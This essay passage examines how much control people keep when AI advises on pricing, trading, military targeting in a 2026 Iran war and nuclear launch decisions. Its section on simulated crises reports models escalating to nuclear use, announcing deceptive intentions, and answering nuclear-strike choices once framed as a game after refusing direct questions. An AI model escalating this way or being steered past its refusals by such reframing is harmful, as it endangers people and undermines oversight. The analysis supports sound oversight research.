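Germany has tried to slow petrol pricing. Since April 2026, stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. They previously changed prices about 20 times a day on average and sometimes 50 times, according to Soha's *Phát hiện nơi có cây xăng tự 'nhảy giá' 50 lần*. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first review found only six or seven changes a day and steadier prices, but probably not cheaper petrol. The motoring club ADAC disagrees that prices are steadier, and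 complains in *Spritpreis-Schock* that they now swing more within the day. By September the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, was discussing whether to scrap the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

The rule may have disappointed because it slows price rises, whereas the earlier German study found that stations with software had become quicker to match cuts, which they can still do within minutes. A station that cuts its price now also has to wait until noon to raise it again, which gives it another reason not to cut. Origo's *Németország intézkedése az embereken csattant* (2026) reports ADAC's earlier warning that oil companies might raise prices further at noon to cover the risk of being stuck with a low price. But war in Iran was driving up fuel prices at the same time, so comparing prices before and after April cannot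 isolate the rule's effect.

Regulators could instead delay the information that sellers receive about each other. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), simulated sellers saw their rivals' prices either one or four time steps late. The longer delay made buyers about 6% better off when the sellers were unequal, their costs stayed flat and they could reprice at every step. It made buyers about 1% worse off when the sellers were equal and costs were falling, so a delay may not help buyers in every market.

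### What people in these firms still decide

People still choose which markets a trading firm enters, whether it pays for a faster link to Chicago, and how much it is prepared to lose. The need for speed puts as little pressure on firms to delegate these decisions to AI as it puts on the pump maker to delegate its plan for Brazil. American rules also keep some responsibility with named people by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify its risk controls every year.

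A risk limit is a value tradeoff, because it sets how much risk the owners will accept for a given profit. But people can enforce it only through a machine. People at Knight had made this strategic choice by setting a $2 million limit on the account where the firm's unwanted shares piled up, but the limit had no effect because nothing in the firm's software stopped the orders when the account passed it.

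Firms divide the decision to switch a system off in a similar way. People choose the conditions in advance and a computer applies them, as with the emergency orders that Drexler expects leaders to prepare. In May 2010, many trading systems paused automatically when prices fell too fast, and people then had to judge whether the prices were real and whether to resume trading. Some firms stayed out, which was prudent for each of them but left fewer buyers in a falling market.

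Pricing software can take over a strategic decision without anyone noticing. For a petrol station owner, whether to undercut the station across the road is a strategic decision by most standards, since it guides thousands of later prices. An owner who tells the software to maximise profit has not made that decision, but the software may make it by learning that price cuts reduce profit. The owner can still change any price, but sees only that margins have improved.

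## Military planning and targeting in the 2026 Iran war

War is a harder test of human review than building a factory, as Lee conceded. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, AI software that identifies targets and proposes ways to hit them. Officials say people made every final decision, so the dispute is about how much control those decisions gave those people.

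### How Maven proposes a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Palantir, a data company, has been its main contractor since shortly after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024.

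Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the screen with a yellow box. When a user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

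Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the two together to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Maven is formally only an AI adviser, but ranking targets by importance requires judging how much a missile battery matters compared with a factory or a general, and that depends partly on what the war is for. The Pentagon has not published the weights Maven uses, whereas the American network that allocates donor lungs publishes the weights it uses to rank patients.

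### What officials, reporters and critics say

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the main official account in a video on 11 March. He said American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not name any AI system. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

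These totals count targets struck but don't show how many the software proposed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. The Decoder puts the number at roughly 1,000 on the first day alone. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says instead that people had compiled lists of fixed targets over decades and that AI mostly helped find unknown or moving ones. All three could be right if Maven ranked and scheduled many targets that people had already listed.

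The best public evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from American army exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that used more than 2,000. That comparison concerns output more than accuracy. Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to a 2024 report described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The software has improved since then.

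Faster information also protected American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by an Air Force officer, quotes a general saying that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That helps an aircrew under threat a great deal, without requiring anyone to give up a decision about whom to attack.

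Critics worry mainly about the approval of targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Supporters sometimes answer that better information will spare civilians, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it did when American forces first used Maven in Somalia. The critics' case about Iran would be stronger if they could show how long reviewers spent on each target, but the Pentagon has not disclosed this.

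### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that U.S. forces were responsible. Central Command received the findings of an investigation in April, according to KEYT, but O'Connor reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

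The error fairly clearly came from an outdated database entry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a separate system, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Staff also ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

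AI's part in the strike is much less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated records. Investigators listed over-reliance on AI as one of the causes, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data,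 though it has since added functions that check for such inconsistencies.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the false record and failed to correct it, the software passed it on, and people approved the result. It is unknown whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list, whether Claude had any part in it, and whether reviewers without Maven would have caught the mistake. They might have missed it too, because planners had probably listed the compound long before.

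Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site. If five reviewers each caught half of all errors independently, only about 3% of errors would get past them. But if all five rely on the same false record, the later reviews add almost nothing to the first. A civilian-harm team might have brought in other information, but Bloomberg reported that Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and that nobody on the team examined the site. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources and advisers on the civilian surroundings.

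David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, said he believed a person made the decision at Minab, with help from AI. A person very likely did have the formal authority to decide. But the reviewers had little effective authority over this target if nothing they saw showed that it was a school.

### Less time for each review

An essay in War on the Rocks on oversight of targeting divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. Reviewers would have had so little time only if one person had approved every strike in turn on the day itself. In fact many people work at once, and they assess fixed targets in advance. For the opening attack, they reportedly had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, because talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before. A better formula for the average time is

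time per review = reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of proposals

When software finds targets faster, reviewers get more proposals. They then have proportionally less time for each one, unless the army adds reviewers or makes them work longer.

Suppose an army has 20 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, or 160 hours in all. Before it buys an AI system, it gets 80 proposals a day, which gives reviewers two hours for each. With the system, it gets 800, which leaves 12 minutes for each. A full check, in which a reviewer compares old and new images and searches public records, takes 45 minutes and catches 90% of outdated records. A quick look takes 5 minutes and catches 10%. The reviewers now have time for 140 full checks and 660 quick looks. If 1% of proposals rest on an outdated record, and nobody can tell in advance which ones, the results are as follows.

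| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals a day | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| Full checks by people | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| Outdated records a day | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Outdated records missed a day | 0.08 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

Proposals rise tenfold, but missed errors rise about 76-fold, even though the reviewers' skill and the quality of the data are unchanged. In the last column, software catches 80% of the outdated records before people see them. The essay in War on the Rocks recommends something like this, with a second AI system that continually challenges the first system's proposals. The second system would help less if both relied on the same database.

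The army could instead use 75 reviewers to fully check all 800 proposals, or keep its original 20 and fully check 213 a day, more than two and a half times as many as it handled before. Even with 20 reviewers, it can work much faster without lowering its standard of review, as long as commanders accept fewer strikes than the software could support.

How long planners can spend checking a target depends on what it is. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, so they could miss the chance to destroy it if they did a full check. The school building in Minab, however, had stood in the same place for about a decade. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a reason to strike many places at once, but less reason to approve all of them at the same speed. They could have reserved quick reviews for mobile targets.

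### The Las Vegas planning trial and Agent Network

After finding a target, the staff also has to plan how to reach it. In September 2025, the US Air Force compared AI tools with human planners on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. A unit from Nellis Air Force Base hosted the trial at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, though many accounts place it at the base itself.

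In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

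Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% score had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written orders into a form its software could use. The human planners had about 20 pages to read and faced an hour of unfamiliar problems under deliberately stressful conditions. Most had trained for air operations but also had to plan for other services. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and drawing up possible plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

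These conditions favoured the AI, although people in real wars also face unfamiliar problems with little time. One participant called some of the AI plans "80% solutions" that gave planners a good start. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an earlier trial in the same series, AI tools produced plans about 400 times faster than people, but not all of the plans would have worked. The scoring also covered only tactics. A plan passed if it could work with the available fuel and forces, and the test did not assess whether the attack was worth making.

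In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which brings this kind of planning closer to daily use. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. People still select the targets and decide how much risk to accept, so Agent Network is formally an adviser, like Maven.

Because the system scans continuously, it has more influence than an adviser who waits for a question. It affects which battlefield changes the commander hears about and when, much as staff do when they judge whether a planned decision point has arrived. If it never presents a pause in the fighting as an option, a busy commander may not think of one.

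The essay recommends that headquarters cut the staff who gather and format information but keep the experienced officers who can challenge it. That is sensible if armies can tell the two groups apart, but officers may have learned to challenge plans by spending years building them. A smaller staff also has less time to review each option. An enemy that knows the staff depends on the software can feed the software decoys and false signals.

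### Does AI make human judgment more important?

Experience with AI affects how well people judge its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

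The participants were ordinary adults with no lives at stake, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, the pattern is worrying for a system that spreads quickly. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. If so, about half of them at any time have used it for less than six months, and many may have gained a little experience with it and trust it too much as a result.

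*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, makes the main argument for the continuing value of human judgment. They argue that AI works well when the data are good and people have settled what they want. In war, enemies hide and deceive, and commanders disagree about what counts as success. Machines can take over tasks with good data and simple goals, such as some logistics. When the data are good but the goals are contested, people and machines should work together. When the goal looks simple but the data are poor, an army risks automating too early. Minab resembles this last case, because destroying a naval base is a clear enough goal, but the record of where the base ended was wrong.

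Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that once an army relies on AI, enemies will attack its data and confuse its goals, which would make human skill even more valuable. Lindsay adds in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that seeing farther and striking faster gives military organisations much more information to process.

One reply is that judgment takes time, and a fast opponent can leave too little of it. The essay on oversight describes a hypothetical commander responsible for many deaths who is about to leave a compound, with no intelligence on where he will go next. A strike would be legal, but the building is near an important cultural site, and he is in touch with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. If he is leaving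 in ten minutes, the advisers have only that long to weigh the benefit of killing him against the risk to the talks.

Both sides may be right. If AI finds a hundred such men a week instead of two, people face fifty times as many hard choices and have less time for each, so judgment becomes more important even as armies exercise less of it. Leaders could settle some cases beforehand, for example by forbidding strikes on anyone connected with the talks. But the talks are secret, so the staff who run the targeting system may not know whom to protect. Lee's point about private conversations applies here too, and it is a reason to keep a well-informed person in the process even if software has checked every target.

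### The rules on autonomous weapons and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy on autonomous weapons does little to guarantee that time. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

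It also applies to weapons and does not cover most advice to commanders. A cruise missile fired at coordinates that a person approved is not autonomous under this definition, even if the person looked at them for only ten seconds. A rule aimed at Maven would have to cover that review, perhaps by setting a minimum check for fixed targets or requiring a source outside the main database.

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued in 2026 over who should set such limits. Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude but prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop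 using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and early results were mixed. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks.

Under the Pentagon's terms, an elected government and the law would set the limits, while Anthropic's terms would let a private supplier refuse some lawful uses. Neither prohibition prevents Claude from ranking targets for a person to approve, so the dispute was not about the kind of work that Maven did in Iran. A victory for either side would therefore not have solved the problem of hurried review.

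The war also showed how hard it can be to withdraw an AI system from a military that relies on it. The Decoder noted that the military used Claude in Iran even though Washington had just banned it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that his department had depended on one AI supplier and could not easily enable other models inside classified systems. The president kept his formal authority over the software, but he could not exercise it quickly without disrupting the war.

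### Who chose the strategy?

Trump ordered the attack, and nothing published so far suggests that software chose the war's aims or date. Maven was used mostly for tactical work, but a target list can contain strategic decisions. The first day's targets, more than a thousand in all, included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was killed in the strikes. Killing a country's ruler is a strategic decision, regardless of who or what first proposed it, because it can't be reversed and it changes whom one can negotiate with.

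The speed of AI-assisted targeting may have influenced strategy more broadly by making a short, overwhelming campaign look more promising. CSIS estimates that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what American forces could have managed before Maven. Cooper has said that the United States achieved its military objectives in under forty days, but in July he reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

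Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the speed and number of strikes for progress towards victory. If so, their problem was similar to that of the pump maker's directors, whose menu compared options only on profit and risk. A system that counts targets can show a commander that 13,000 have been destroyed, but that doesn't mean Iran is closer to accepting his government's terms.

People made this mistake long before AI. O'Connor points out that American leaders also complained of running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. To show that Maven changed the strategy, historians would need evidence that Trump or his advisers chose this campaign because of its speed, or rejected a slower one. The public evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that AI made one option easier and people with other options chose it.

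A faster rival did not force the United States to delegate strategic decisions either. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says that a system that does in seconds what used to take hours makes an adversary obsolete, but he sells such a system, and Iran continued to fight. The United States was also far stronger than Iran, so it could have fought more slowly without risking defeat. Two more equal powers would be in a situation closer to the delegation game between trading firms, because each would fear being slower than the other. According to the essay on headquarters, China's procurement documents describe AI advisers partly as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers. An army that distrusts its officers' judgment has less reason to wait for it, and if that army acts sooner, its opponents would have less time to use their own judgment.

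## Nuclear launch decisions, which states say they will keep

A nuclear launch is clearly a strategic decision, because nobody can reverse it and it could kill millions of people. A leader may have only minutes to make it, which leaves little time to deliberate. A launch decision is therefore a hard test of Drexler's view that people can plan slowly for emergencies and still respond fast.

### From missile warning to launch order

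A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The table gives a rough sequence for the American response to such an attack. The times are public estimates by former officials and launch officers, notably Bruce Blair. The real figures are secret, and published accounts differ by several minutes.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
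| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust | Detection: distinguish a missile from a fire or a reflection |
| 1–5 | Officers judge whether the warning is real | Assessment: estimate the chance of an attack and its likely targets |
| 5–12 | Radars pick up the missiles, and advisers brief the president | Options: draft and rank possible responses |
| 12–20 | The president decides | Authorisation: make the choice |
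| 20–25 | Officers send the order, and crews launch the missiles | Carry out the order |
| About 30 | Warheads land | |

The US president alone can order a launch, without anyone's consent. The decision would have to be quick mainly because incoming warheads could destroy missiles in fixed silos before they are launched. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, leaving almost no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

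In the table, the president has 8 of the 30 minutes to decide. Detection and assessment take 5, the briefing takes 7, the launch takes 5, and the missiles need another 5 to get clear. If AI halved the time for assessment and briefing, the president would have about 14 minutes. That extra time to think is a good argument for using AI in the early steps.

However, officers also use those early minutes to check for a false alarm. If an AI system does that work, the president may have more time but less independent evidence. Kimball (2026) also warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leaders under pressure may get computer-written lists of options that leave out more creative responses. With only eight minutes, leaders would not have time to ask for other options.

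### What the promises cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The promises cover different parts of the launch sequence.

| Date | Who made the commitment | What people are to control |
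|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress, by law | The carrying out of the president's decision |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
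| 2026 | Russia, in a report on its treaty obligations | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the nuclear field |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions about nuclear weapons |

Biden and Xi affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it. But a president could keep this promise and still launch nuclear weapons because an AI system wrongly reported an attack.

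The 2022 joint paper also covers the information that leads to a launch decision, and the Trump administration repeated that broader commitment in May 2026. The narrower American law makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. It therefore protects how a decision is carried out much better than it protects the information that leads to it.

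Mexico proposed the broadest measure, the General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not binding, and the nuclear weapons states all abstained or voted against it, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

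Later statements have mostly added supporters without nuclear weapons. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, News India Times (2026) reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. In December, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

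None of these commitments gives other countries a way to check compliance. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) points out that states have not agreed on what "human control" means. The American military uses "in the loop" for systems that need an operator to select and authorise each target. A system with a person "on the loop" acts unless somebody stops it, so the decision to act is delegated to the system.

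*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) lists verification among the main difficulties and recommends that states also limit themselves. Inspectors can count silos and submarines, but a programmer could remove an approval step from the software after the inspectors leave. Governments also have good reason to hide how their command systems work, because an enemy could use the details to attack those systems. Kimball proposes regular reports and independent audits, which would help if states allowed auditors in.

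For now, the strongest reason to believe states' promises to keep launch decisions in human hands is probably that heads of state want this power for themselves. But their self-interest is less likely to stop them from letting AI produce the warnings and options that inform the decision, because they may see those steps as technical.

### Delegation before AI

Leaders have already delegated some control over nuclear weapons, mostly to other people. President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use them if an attack made it impossible to reach him, and Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of these instructions. British prime ministers write a letter for each missile submarine, with orders for its commander to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

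The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Outsiders know about it mainly from Soviet veterans, notably Colonel Valery Yarynich, whose account David Hoffman retells in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders had to activate the system first, presumably in a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet soil for the light, tremors and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected these signs and the system had lost contact with the military leadership, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

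According to this account, the Soviet military considered a version without people and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but there is no reliable public account of how it works now or whether it uses AI. The officers in the bunker had formal authority to refuse, but they may have had little authority in practice, because they would have been cut off from everyone else while a machine indicated that their country was under nuclear attack.

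A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law doesn't specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles might soon leave an American president too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system that would detect an attack, decide what to do based on responses people had chosen in advance, and direct the forces without a human decision at the time. General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said soon afterwards that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back from using AI. Later American policy rules the proposal out.

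### Deterrence and false alarms

Automatic retaliation could deter an attacker who hopes that a country's leaders won't strike back. Once a first strike has destroyed their country, surviving leaders gain little by killing millions of people in return, and they might die before they can retaliate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But the threat can deter only rivals who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret.

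The main objection to delegating launch decisions is that warning systems make mistakes. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

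Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. Still, he supplied a fact that the system had not taken into account, like the broken leg in Meehl's example of the professor. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) reports dozens of nuclear close calls since 1945.

A rough calculation shows how reliable an automatic retaliation system would have to be. Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.1% a year and the system would halve it. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a mistaken launch would be about as bad as an attack, the system makes the country safer only if it launches by mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average. To show with 95% confidence that it is this reliable from experience alone, engineers would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch. They could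 instead test the system on millions of simulated alarms, but the tests would cover only the kinds of alarm that somebody had thought of.

An automated launch system that waits for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground tremors, would not have repeated the error of 1983, when sunlight on clouds set off a false missile warning. A system meant to fire before the enemy's warheads land must rely on the warning alone. Yarynich argued that Perimeter, which waited for explosions, made war less likely because leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait. On this view, the Soviet Union automated part of its response so that its leaders would not have to rush their decision.

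### Language models in simulated crises

Payne notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use such models for analysis and advice. Researchers have therefore tested how these models behave when playing national leaders.

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues gave five AI models, all now old, control of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though that game had no nuclear options.

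Payne's study used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield) in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear action, which could be as mild as an alert, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

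GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back, but won six of eight when there was one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Leaders facing a real missile attack would also have a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in a test without one might not advise caution in a crisis.

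The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The study covered only 21 games and had no human players, so it can't show how often models would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, or whether people would have played more cautiously.

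No one appears to have replicated the study, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a different way. It gave them 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked them to recommend one of a few listed actions. Varying the country and the wording produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

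The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Repetition could explain much of the gap between the studies, and Payne's scoring rules and aggressive leaders may explain some of the rest. Testing a model on single questions may therefore understate the risk of having it advise throughout a crisis.

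Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When they asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear action in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

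A leader's staff could run a model many times in seconds and report how much its answers vary. This would expose unstable advice, but not advice that is consistently bad. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. The benchmark is limited because it used single multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison.

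Safety training may also protect less than it appears to. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine in the study took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

### Forces that can wait

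Leaders have less reason to hurry if enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, each with one warhead, and a typical American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads. If an attack destroyed every silo and only four submarines survived at sea, the president could still retaliate with about 360 warheads, hours or days later. By then it would be clear whether the attack was real and who had launched it.

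Speed therefore matters much less in nuclear deterrence than in electronic trading, where a market maker whose message arrives second loses the trade. A country that retaliates a day late can still inflict the damage it threatened. A rival that automated its launch decisions would gain little from its speed if it could not destroy the submarines. States with forces that can survive an attack are thus under less competitive pressure to automate than the short warning times suggest. Kimball recommends that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would relieve the pressure without any agreement about AI.

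Even if the weapons survived, an attack that killed the leaders or cut their links to the submarines could leave nobody with both the authority and the means to respond. Eisenhower's instructions, the British letters and Perimeter all dealt with this problem. Governments can also reduce it by keeping successors in separate places and having several independent means of communication, which leave the decision with a person who is alive to make it.

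AI could restore the pressure by helping an enemy find submarines. Suppose eight American submarines are at sea and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, there is still a 57% chance that at least one survives. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, and that submarine's chance of surviving would be only 10%. The chances might not be independent, though, because a breakthrough that revealed one submarine could reveal all eight.

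Missile defences could have a similar effect if they could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, and so could attacks with conventional weapons. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI targeting might hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. States with small arsenals and few or no missile submarines, such as North Korea and Pakistan, have the most to fear from these threats.

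If leaders came to believe that an enemy's AI system could track their submarines, they might plan to launch on warning again, even if the system could not find them. The enemy could not easily reassure them, because proving what its sensors miss would mean revealing how the sensors work.

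## AI managers, board members and ministers

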